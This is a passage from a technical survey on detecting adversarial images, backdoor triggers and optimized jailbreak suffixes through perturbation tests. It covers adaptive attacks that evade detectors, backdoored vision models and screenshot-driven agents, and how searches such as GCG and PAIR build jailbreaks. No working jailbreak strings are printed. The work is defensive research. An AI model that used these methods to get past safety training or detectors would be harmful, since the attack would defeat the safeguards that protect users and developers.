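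4. Flag the image if the standardized score reaches the threshold for that pair for at least one label *z*. The thresholds keep the false positive rate below a chosen level, such as 1%.

Suppose the altered cat picture has a logit of 9 for "desktop computer" and 4 for "cat", so the log-odds of "cat" against "desktop computer" are −5. With noise they average −3, a change of +2. Suppose also that for real photos of computers, noise changes the same log-odds by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The altered picture's standardized score is then (2 − 0.3)/0.5 = 3.4, so a test with a threshold of 2.5 would flag it.

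The standardization matters because some classes are easier to confuse than others. Noise might make a natural image of a cat look more like a dog but hardly ever more like a truck, so a single threshold would be too strict for one pair and too loose for the other. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of labels, and ImageNet, with a thousand categories, has 999,000.

Roth and colleagues tested PGD with the smallest limit on pixel changes at which nearly every attack succeeded, which was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of the images made against their best network, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. For two smaller networks, it caught 95.0% and 93.8%, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On ImageNet, it caught 99.6% to 99.9% across five networks and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 1.9% of natural photos. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead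 of 10 made almost no difference.

The test did slightly worse on Carlini-Wagner images, catching 91.6% of them at a false positive rate of 4.8%. Feature squeezing, by contrast, caught all of these images but only about half of the iterative ones.

The test is slow because it runs the network on many noisy copies. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020) needed only one noisy copy in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*. They computed the direction in which a further attack would push the image, before and after adding noise. The two directions are usually similar for natural images but often differ a lot for adversarial ones. Their detector also compares these directions with the direction for the most similar natural image with the same label. Its AUROC, averaged over five attacks, was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet.

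### Why noise favors the true label

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images made with PGD were slightly further from the nearest boundary than natural images, with average distances of 0.37 and 0.27. Closeness to the boundary therefore doesn't explain why these adversarial images are fragile.

The altered pictures differ from ordinary ones in their surroundings. An altered CIFAR-10 picture was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other picture in the collection. Roth and colleagues also mapped the network's probability for the true label on flat slices through the original and the altered picture. On average, the altered picture sat inside a narrow cone of the wrong label, with the true label on every side. A step along the direction of the attack keeps the wrong label, but a step sideways tends to lead out of the cone, and nearly all random noise points sideways.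 A boundary curved like this could explain the 85% recovery on CIFAR-10.

The network's internal calculations fit this account. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, so only one direction in feature space affects the log-odds between two labels. PGD moves the features much further in that direction than random noise of the same size. Roth and colleagues conjecture that such a large effect depends on an exact pattern of pixel changes, which noise partly destroys. They leave open which properties of a network cause this.

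However, noise doesn't always restore the correct label. In their experiments, the correct label's probability rose faster than any other label's, but on average it never became the highest.

### Many kinds of noise with the same effect

Dziedzic and Krishnan did restore most labels by adding noise, probably because their attacks changed each picture as little as possible, whereas Roth and colleagues used PGD attacks that could change it by the full amount allowed.

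Dziedzic and Krishnan compared three kinds of random noise (Gaussian, uniform and Laplace) with three kinds of compression (removing fine detail, reducing the number of colors, and keeping only the dominant patterns in the picture). All six restored about the same share of labels, and they worked best when they changed the picture by about the same total amount, so the strength of the disturbance matters much more than its type. Even methods designed for photographs, such as removing fine detail, did no better than plain random noise.

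Dziedzic and Krishnan computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian to find out why adversarial images are so sensitive. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the network's confidence curves along its main directions of curvature, and on average they were about ten times larger at adversarial images than at natural ones. Their sum, the trace, determines the average effect of weak noise. If all the eigenvalues are ten times larger, with the same signs, so is that effect. A few very large eigenvalues would matter less, since random noise rarely points in their directions.

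The adversarial pictures also had unusual slopes, which measure how strongly small pixel changes affect the network's error on each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. For 99% of natural pictures, the label that the network chose was the least sensitive of the ten. This was true of only 1% of the pictures from a standard Carlini-Wagner attack. The difference would make an almost perfect test for this one attack, but the anomaly became less common as the attack moved pictures further from the originals.

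The effect of noise fades in the same way. When Dziedzic and Krishnan gradually added noise to an altered ImageNet photo, the network first kept the wrong label, then returned to the correct one, and finally gave an unrelated one. They call the middle range of noise the recovery window. It was wide when the attack had barely changed the photo, narrowed as the attack changed it more, and eventually disappeared.

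A defender can't solve this by adding more noise, because noise also lowers accuracy on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise of up to 3% of the pixel range lowered that accuracy by about one percentage point, to 92.59%. Accuracy fell to 85.2% with noise of up to 7%, and to 70.67% with noise of up to 10%.

The similarity between kinds of noise also helps attackers, who don't need to know exactly which one the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan made adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures that allowed for Laplace noise and then tried them on all six defences. Accuracy was 47% with Laplace noise, 39% with uniform noise, about 24% with Gaussian noise, and 3% when the defender removed fine detail.

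### Images that match natural ones

Roth and colleagues tried to evade their own test, as an informed attacker might. They tuned PGD to succeed on average over 100 noisy copies of each image. The test still caught 71.4% of the images made against their best network, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. Their argument starts by splitting the change that the test measures into two parts:

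change in log-odds = (average log-odds with noise) + (lead of the chosen label without noise)

For the altered cat, this is −3 + 5 = 2. The change can be large because the image is close to the boundary, where noise often switches the label, and this raises the first part. It can also be large because the image is labeled with unusually high confidence, so noise can reduce the label's lead by more, and this raises the second part.

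Carlini-Wagner images tend to be too close to the decision boundary, while PGD images tend to be too confident. PGD images tuned to survive noise are still too confident, which is why the test still caught most of them.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore made adversarial images that the classifier labeled with about the same confidence as natural ones. The test's original code caught 17% of them on CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value again limited to 8. A version with ten sources of noise, which takes more computation, caught only 10%. Each added check can produce false alarms, so every check has to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate the same. When the images also matched natural ones in their stability under noise, the test caught 0%, and all of them still fooled the classifier.

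*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) independently reached almost the same result with a different network. With strong enough noise, the test caught more than 96% of ordinary adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. With the weakest noise, it caught only 38%. It caught at most 2.2% of images made to have scores like those of natural images, both with and without noise, even at a false positive rate of 5%.

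That is worse than guessing, since flagging 5% of all images at random would catch 5% of these. The likely reason is that natural images vary a good deal while the imitations all resemble a typical one, so the imitations rarely reach the threshold that the most fragile natural images exceed.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the test. A detector trained on the imitations caught 62.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 1.7% once the attacker accounted for the new detector. They then spent 25 rounds alternately improving the attack and retraining the detector. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but 2.9% of images made to evade it.

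These results are consistent with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not. The fragility that Roth and colleagues measured is real, but it comes from what the standard attacks optimize, not from the label being wrong. In a linear classifier, for example, confidence and stability under noise both depend only on the distance to the boundary, so an altered image as far from the boundary as a typical natural image has the same confidence and stability.

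Adversarially trained networks, whose training includes adversarial images with their correct labels, may be an exception. In such a network, it is hard to make an image of one class produce the same logits as a natural image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues expect their method would probably fail there, and they leave open how well the noise test would work.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process images together with text, are still vulnerable to adversarial images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that targets only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model. Targeting only the encoder reduces the computation needed, and the attack was still effective against several current models.

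*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. Such a model can classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a ship". The detector compares the image with a fixed set of more general descriptions and summarizes the scores in 43 numbers. A small neural network then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

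Only two of the detector's 43 numbers measure how much the model's response changes when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. The others describe the response to the unaltered picture, and they seem to account for most of the detector's performance. On CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with PGD, a version with 30 of the numbers, none of them about stability, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.989 for the full detector on the same model. Processing three altered copies as well as the original also increases the time per picture from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

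Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each attack and got AUROCs from 0.91 to more than 0.99. Detectors trained only on PGD still reached at least 0.90 on four other attacks, including one that bends the picture slightly instead of changing its pixel values directly. Most earlier tests offered weaker evidence that a detector works on attacks it wasn't trained on.

When the attack took the detector into account, the average AUROC fell to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of small pictures. Four older methods, which measure how unusual the model's internal representation of a picture is, scored between 0.65 and 0.75 under the same conditions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed these attacks themselves, as Roth and colleagues did when they measured 71.4%. Outside researchers later reduced that figure to zero, so a determined attacker could probably push the AUROC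 below 0.79 and 0.84.

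## Inputs that are too stable

Some adversarial images are more stable than natural photos, as Liu and colleagues found with 4-bit color. Natural images have a typical amount of stability, so a tester can also flag an input that changes too little.

### A noise check and a step check

Natural photos combine two properties that seem to conflict. Random noise rarely changes their label, yet a search that follows the gradient finds another label very close by. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector that requires both:

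1. **Noise check.** Add Gaussian noise to the image and sum the absolute changes in the label probabilities. Reject the image if the sum is large.
2. **Step check.** Run a gradient attack on the image and count the steps until its label changes, once toward a randomly chosen label and once toward any other label. Reject the image if either count is large.

The step check thus attacks every incoming image, and it treats an image that resists the attack as suspicious.

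An attacker can pass the noise check by tuning the image over many noisy copies, but this tuning pushes the image deeper into the region of the wrong label, so a gradient search needs more steps to get out. Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photos. After about 100 steps of the attack, the altered images started to look as stable under noise as natural ones. At almost the same point, the number of steps the search needed to reach a randomly chosen other label started to rise above the level for natural images.

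They then attacked the whole detector, using a search that also aimed to pass every check. The table shows the share of altered ImageNet images that the detector caught when the attack used PGD's usual objective. The false positive rate is 20% in every column.

| Step size of the attack | Noise check alone | Step check alone (random label) | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
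| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The attack mostly failed the noise check when it took small steps, and larger steps got it past that check but made it fail the step check. The full detector's worst result was 49%, and an attack with the Carlini-Wagner objective did no better. Feature squeezing caught almost none of the images from attacks tailored to it. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10% of its range, which often left visible distortions.

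A detector that rejects one natural photo in five isn't practical, and at a false positive rate of 10% the worst result fell to 26%. The test is also slow, at about five seconds per natural photo. On CIFAR-10, natural pictures have both properties to a lesser degree. The network tolerated only a tenth as much noise, and theory suggests that pictures with fewer pixels lie relatively further from the boundary. Yu and colleagues advise using the detector only where both properties hold. Still, 49% against an informed attacker was far better than the results of earlier detectors, and it seemed to show that an altered image can't imitate both properties at once.

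### Images that pass both checks

Natural images satisfy both of the criteria that Yu and colleagues call "mutually exclusive". A real photo of a desktop computer keeps the label "desktop computer" when noise is added, but a few gradient steps change it to another label. The detector therefore depends on a narrower assumption, that no small change to a *cat* photo can produce such an image.

An attacker can probably pass both the noise check and the gradient check. If the decision boundary is flat, an altered image can lie as far past it as natural photos lie from it. That image is as stable under noise as the photos are, and a gradient search has to move it no further to reach the boundary. Pushing the image deeper makes the noise check easier to pass and the gradient check harder, but the attacker can stop at a depth that passes both.

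Tramèr and colleagues showed that real networks have such images too. They stayed within the limits on pixel changes that Yu and colleagues had set, and cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the altered images. The conflict between the checks had made such images hard for the original attack to find, because it had to balance four goals at once.

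The step count was also a poor measure of distance to the boundary, because it partly depended on the network's confidence. The detector made each step proportional to the gradient, which can be as large as 1 where the network is uncertain and smaller than 0.00001 where it is confident. Tramèr and colleagues think steps of a standard size would probably have made the detector more effective, but they leave open whether it would then have withstood an attack.

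### Triggers planted in a model

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker chooses a pattern, called the *trigger*, and fits the network to it, rather than fitting an image to a finished network as in all the attacks above. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker stamps a small square in the corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and changes their labels to 7. The trained network classifies 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, so its owner notices nothing, but it classifies 99.86% of digits with the square as 7s.

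Training optimized the network's weights, but no search selected the stamped digit, so the digit isn't an optimized artifact in the usual sense. The square appeared on hundreds of different training digits, all labeled 7, so the network learned to respond to the square whatever else was in the picture. Athalye's cat image became robust to rescaling in much the same way.

A stamped digit should therefore keep its label even when a tester changes the rest of the picture drastically. STRIP tests for this by blending:

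1. Blend the incoming image with *N* randomly chosen clean images, one at a time.
2. For each blend, compute the entropy of the network's label probabilities, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. The entropy is 0 if one label has all the probability, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 if ten labels share it equally.
3. Average the entropies and flag the image if the average is *below* a threshold. The threshold comes from clean images alone, for example the value that only 1% of them fall below.

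Suppose a tester makes two blends of a clean picture of a ship. The network splits its probability 50/50 between two labels for one blend and 90/10 for the other. The entropies are 1 and 0.47, which average 0.73. For a picture with a trigger, the network gives the attacker's label 99% in both blends, and the average entropy is 0.08. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments the threshold was 0.28, so STRIP would flag only the picture with the trigger.

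The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, not whether the blends get the same label. If the network labeled one blend a dog and the other a truck, both with high confidence, the average entropy would be close to zero, and STRIP would flag the picture even though it was clean and its label had changed.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each experiment, with 100 blends per image. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on a collection of traffic signs. On MNIST, it missed none of the images with a heart-shaped trigger but 1.85% of those with the square trigger. Clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2, compared with about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which left a smaller gap between clean and triggered images. The size of the trigger hardly mattered, and STRIP also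 separated the two groups perfectly when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image.

### Triggers that blending misses

STRIP depends on the trigger working on any image, but an attacker can train the network so that the trigger works only on some. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of stamped images from those seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending in content from the other three classes can switch the backdoor off. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers.

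They also tried to evade their own test by adding blended trigger images with random labels to the training set. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images had about the same entropy as clean ones. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum, which an owner could notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to match the two entropies without this rise.

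Other attacks don't use a fixed patch. WaNet bends the whole picture slightly, and ISSBA adds a different faint pattern to every image. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.475 against WaNet and 0.498 against ISSBA, no better than chance.

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at the maximum pixel value, and records how many of the five copies keep the original label. A high share suggests that the image contains a backdoor trigger. The test needs only the network's labels, not its probabilities. In the paper that introduced it, using some clean images from each class to correct for differences between classes, the test reached an AUROC of 0.925 on WaNet, 0.945 on ISSBA and 0.971 on BadNets, the classic patch attack.

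Multiplication has a weakness, because pixel values can't exceed 255. A purely black-and-white image doesn't change, so it looks as stable as a triggered one. In a bright picture, the area around a white trigger also turns white, and the trigger disappears. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean CIFAR-10 images overall, but 54% to 94% of clean images from the attacker's target class. They also measured an AUROC of only 0.672 for SCALE-UP on WaNet, far below what Guo and colleagues had reported for the same attack and dataset.

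IBD-PSC changes the network instead of the image. It multiplies certain scaling parameters in the last layers by 1.5, makes five versions of the network, each with more layers changed than the last, and averages their confidence in the label the unmodified network gave the image. It flags the image if the average is above 0.9. Hou and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a large enough amplification makes a backdoored network give *every* image the attacker's label. Clean images usually start with a different label, so their label changes, while triggered images already have the attacker's label and keep it.

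By the same logic, clean images from the target class should keep their label too. IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69% of them under WaNet, but at most about 18% under seven other attacks. Its AUROC averaged 0.992 over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and fell as low as 0.819 under an attack that Hou and colleagues designed to evade it. Unlike SCALE-UP, it needs access to the network's weights.

*TED++* (2025) counts IBD-PSC among the most effective defences of this kind, but its performance depends on how balanced the training data is. *RPP* (2026) compared balanced training sets with ones in which some classes are much larger than others. With balanced data, IBD-PSC caught 99.4% of BadNets images at a false positive rate of 4.5%. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it caught 51.7% and wrongly flagged 17.8% of clean images. SCALE-UP's detection rate fell from 100% to 67.3% and its false positive rate rose from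 19.3% to 54.1%, leaving it only slightly better than flagging images at random.

### What the search had to withstand

Attackers can also get this kind of stability without modifying the network. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated that a single faint pattern, called a *universal perturbation*, can change the network's label on most natural images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) requires that the pattern *v* stay below a size limit and that, for a randomly drawn image *X*, the label of *X* + *v* differ from the label of *X* with probability at least 1 − δ. According to another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a search over about 2,000 images can find a pattern that changes the label on at least half of all images. Such patterns often work on other networks, especially similar ones.

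A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of pictures, unlike an ordinary adversarial change, which has to work on only one. It therefore withstands a change of picture, but the definition doesn't require it to withstand noise or compression. It also doesn't have to produce the same wrong label each time, so blending could still produce a mixture of labels. Guo and colleagues tested a version that aims at one label, and an attacker had also used that version as a backdoor trigger. STRIP's AUROC was 0.671, compared with 0.989 for a BadNets patch. SCALE-UP scored 0.830, its lowest result among six attacks on CIFAR-10.

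An optimized input may be more stable than natural ones if the tester's perturbation resembles changes covered during the search, as backdoor training covers changes of background. Otherwise, it may break easily. The same applies to flat optima, which come from searches under noise.

An attacker can even make triggered inputs unstable instead of too stable. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored network to give triggered images their correct labels when the pixel values were multiplied. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, but the trigger stopped working under small random noise that hardly affected the ordinary backdoor. Guo and colleagues conclude that a defender could add noise. However, an attacker could also train on noisy copies, and the failure of the two-sided image detector suggests that defenders should not count on two checks being hard to evade together.

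Some recent detectors flag inputs when the model's response to a change is either unusually strong or unusually weak. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) applies the scaling idea this way to models that generate images from text. Its detector strengthens or weakens the connections between the prompt and the image, summarizes the model's response as a list of numbers, and flags the prompt if that response is too far from the center of the responses for clean prompts.

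*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests separately for too much and too little response in agents that operate software by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. The researchers planted five kinds of visual trigger in a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. STRIP caught 93.7% of the attacks that used a fixed icon in the corner of the screen, but at most 16.9% of any other kind. SCALE-UP never raised an alarm, because its score can take only a few values and the inputs' scores tied at the threshold.

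The paper's own test replaces the user's instruction with one that names a different button and, separately, blurs parts of the screen one at a time. Each time, it measures how far the model's internal state moves, compared with ordinary steps that are equally unusual. An agent controlled by a trigger may react too little to the new instruction, too much to the blurring of one region, or both. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the test caught between 89.8% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the trigger.

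Neither measurement was enough alone. One trigger was an icon at a random position that made the agent click on it. The reaction to new instructions exposed 96.5% of these attacks, but the reaction to blurring exposed only 43.5%. Another trigger was a faint pattern over the whole screen, and Kou and colleagues had trained that model to keep obeying new instructions while the pattern was present. The reaction to instructions exposed only 17.8% of these attacks, while the reaction to blurring exposed 94.9%. The training had removed the unusual stability under new instructions but not the unusual sensitivity to blurring. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss a trigger that lets the agent obey new instructions normally and doesn't depend on any region the test blurs.

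## Optimized jailbreak suffixes

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the chatbot to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks contain an *adversarial suffix*, a string produced by an automated search and added to the end of the request. Text can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel value can, so both the search and the perturbation test have to replace whole tokens or characters.

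### How the search works

The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its response with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is", because a model that has started this way usually goes on to comply. GCG scores each suffix by the log-probability of that opening. In each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements that should raise the score, tries 512 versions of the suffix with one token replaced in each, and keeps the best. The standard 500 steps require 256,000 queries, which took about 90 minutes per suffix on a fast graphics processor in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

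The score depends only on how the response starts, so readable suffixes have no advantage. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, GCG's usual length. Almost all of them are gibberish, including the ones GCG finds.

Changing characters does a lot of damage to such a string. The suffixes for Llama 2 averaged about 95 characters, or nearly five per token. If 10% of the characters change at random, about 40% of the tokens contain at least one changed character. A language model can often work out a misspelled word from the rest of an ordinary sentence, but gibberish provides little context for doing so.

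### Perturb, query and vote

SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and change *q*% of the characters in each. The defence doesn't know where a suffix might be, so the changes can fall anywhere in the prompt. They can be *swaps* (random characters replace scattered ones), a *patch* (random characters replace a continuous stretch) or *insertions*.
2. Send each copy to the model and check whether the response is a jailbreak.
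3. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the others. A tie therefore counts as safe.

For GCG, the check counts a response as a jailbreak if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so combining the results across copies is effectively a vote on whether to refuse. If complying scores 1 and refusing scores 0, and the model complies with the original prompt, then the drop *T* of a perturbation test is the share of copies that the model refuses.

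Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot based on Llama, and on 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1% when it used swaps and more than six copies. Suffixes that Robey and colleagues tuned against an approximation of the defence did no better.

The phrase list also counts some harmless replies as jailbreaks. When 20% of the characters were changed, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. That reply contains no phrase from the list, so it counted as a jailbreak. As a result, with few copies, changing more characters seemed to make the attack stronger.

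### What the 10% figure measures

Robey and colleagues also report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters cuts the attack's success rate to below 1%. They report this for insertions and patches in the text, but for swaps in the accompanying figure's caption. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, contains the same contradiction. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) repeats the claim about insertions and patches.

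Other results in the original paper support the caption only when several copies vote. With two copies and 10% of the characters changed, the attack on Vicuna still succeeded 13.9% of the time with swaps, 19.1% with insertions and 39.8% with patches. A tie counts as safe, so the attack had to succeed on both copies. It must succeed on one copy at least as often as on both, so a single round of 10% changes can't have cut success on Vicuna to below 1%. The comparison is slightly loose because SmoothLLM also garbles the request in front of the suffix. An appendix describes the figure as the result of SmoothLLM runs with 2 to 10 copies. The 1% rate therefore probably describes swaps combined with voting, and a single suffix is less fragile than that rate suggests.

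### The certificate

Let α be the probability that one perturbed copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the probability that the defence succeeds is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) · α^*t* · (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. Voting helps a defence that usually works on a single copy. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. If the defence usually fails on a single copy, voting makes it worse. With α = 0.4, the success rate falls from 40% for a single copy to 37% for ten, and more than half of the successes with ten copies are five-to-five ties.

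To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters are changed and works if fewer are. α is then the probability that random swaps change at least *k* characters in the suffix.

Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *m*_S of them in the suffix, and the defence picks *M* positions to change. The probability that exactly *i* of these positions fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution:

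C(*m*_S, *i*) · C(*m* − *m*_S, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*)

The first factor in the published certificate is C(*M*, *i*), but it should be C(*m*_S, *i*). For example, if a prompt has 10 characters, 6 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes one, the change falls in the suffix with probability 6/10, but the published formula gives 1/10. The dissertation has the same error, and Pratap and colleagues copied it.

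The error is large at realistic lengths. The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so swapping 10% of them replaces 16. For *k* = 8, the correct count gives α ≈ 0.78, after allowing for the one replacement in 100 that matches the original character by chance. With ten copies, the defense then succeeds about 99% of the time. The published formula gives an α of at most 0.00002 for any *k* of 1 or more. Robey and colleagues plot high success probabilities for similar settings, so they presumably used the correct count.

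The assumption makes the guarantee very sensitive to *q*. At 5%, the defence changes only 8 characters, and all of them would have to fall in the suffix. α then drops below 0.01 and the certificate guarantees practically nothing, although 5% was enough to halve the attack's success rate in the experiments.

### A gradual decline

In real suffixes, the attack doesn't stop working at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured GCG's success on Llama 2 as they changed more and more characters. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For *i* swapped characters, the fitted curve is

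success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376*i*) + 0.013

This is the curve we would expect if each swap had a 31% chance of breaking the attack and a small share of attacks survived any number of swaps. After ten swaps, roughly 10% of a suffix, the curve gives a success rate of 2.0%. A separate curve gives 9.7% for a patch of ten characters. A patch damages fewer separate tokens and may miss the characters that matter most.

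Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the all-or-nothing assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, after at least *k* of its characters change, the jailbreak works with probability at most ε. The lower bound for α is then (1 − ε) times the probability that at least *k* changes fall in the suffix. They calculate that probability with the correct hypergeometric count.

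In their worked example, an organization wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters swapped, they recommend ten copies. But their formula gives α ≥ 0.93, so two copies would be enough, with a success rate of 99.5%.

That result assumes that every suffix has a 5% chance of surviving in each copy. The attack would then succeed in a majority vote among ten copies about three times in a million. But if one suffix in twenty always survives and the rest never do, 5% of attacks succeed however many copies are used. The average success rate is the same in both cases, and the curves show only averages over many suffixes, so a tester would need to perturb each suffix repeatedly to tell the cases apart.

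*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) derives a simpler condition that covers any defence of this kind. The vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is at least ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*N*). With ten copies and a 95% target, this threshold is 0.89, although by the exact sum about 0.70 is enough. To convert the threshold into an amount of noise, the paper assumes that α rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that changes. All three guarantees assume that the attack is fragile, so none of them is evidence of fragility.

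### Fluent jailbreaks

Some automated searches produce jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's response and revises the prompt, often by adding a role or an innocent-sounding reason for the request. AutoDAN-Turbo searches for persuasion strategies and combines them. These prompts are also optimized, like GCG's suffixes, because a search selected them for their effect on the target.

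Character noise affects them less. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's as more characters changed, and levelled off higher. Lin and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against all three attacks and also measured how well the defended models followed ordinary instructions. The table gives percentages without and with SmoothLLM.

| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Ordinary instructions followed |
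|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2 → 8.6 | 98 → 52 | 80 → 52 | 38.1 → 19.8 |
| Llama 2 | 49.4 → 0.8 | 12 → 6 | 31 → 24 | 36.6 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4 → 12.0 | 32 → 24 | 60 → 53 | 61.6 → 31.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 56 → 34 | 64 → 56 | 63.2 → 44.0 |

On Vicuna, the noise roughly halved PAIR's success, but it also halved the model's performance on ordinary instructions, so the fluent attacks were no more fragile than natural prompts. On Qwen2.5, the most recent of the four models, all three attacks, even GCG, held up better than ordinary instructions. The comparison is rough because the instruction test checks exact requirements, such as writing only in lowercase, that a few wrong characters can easily obscure. But a perturbation test can identify optimized prompts only if they are more fragile than natural ones, and only GCG on the two older models clearly was.

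### Optimization or gibberish

A much simpler defence, the perplexity filter, detects GCG strings without perturbing the prompt. It rejects prompts whose *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is above a threshold. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, so their tokens were on average harder to predict than a random draw from 1,000 equally likely ones. To avoid rejecting unusual but harmless text, Alon and Kamfonas added a small classifier that also uses the prompt's length.

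Robey and colleagues compared such a filter with SmoothLLM on four models. GCG's average success rate was 23.75% without a defence, 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM. Just deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary cut the rate to 3.75%. So for GCG, a test of fragility catches little that a test for gibberish would miss.

PAIR separates the two tests better. Deleting non-dictionary words left its average success rate at 53%, but the filter lowered it to 35.75% and SmoothLLM to 21.25%. Character noise therefore stops some attacks written in readable text. One possible reason is that PAIR keeps a prompt once it has worked, so some of its prompts succeeded by luck and would fail on a second attempt. Sending the unchanged prompts several times would show how much of the drop under SmoothLLM comes from the noise, but Robey and colleagues don't report doing this.

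Zhang and colleagues try to detect more kinds of attack by varying the perturbation. JailGuard has 18 ways of altering text or images, 16 of them random and two guided by the meaning of the input. The choice of alteration greatly affects which attacks the test detects, so the default setting combines several. Lin and colleagues similarly found that character changes worked better against GCG and word changes worked better against PAIR.

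JailGuard compares the responses to the altered copies with one another, so it may miss a very fragile suffix. If every copy gets the same refusal, the responses agree, as they do for a harmless prompt. Comparing them with the response to the original prompt would reveal the difference.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of optimization. That would require comparing fluent jailbreaks found by a search with equally fluent ones that nobody had selected for success, using the same requests, model and noise. The results support only the narrower conclusion that character noise detects strings whose effect depends on an exact sequence of tokens. GCG's suffixes depend on exact tokens because its search selects them only for their effect on the model, while PAIR's prompts work mainly through their meaning, which survives a few typing errors.

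### The cost to ordinary prompts

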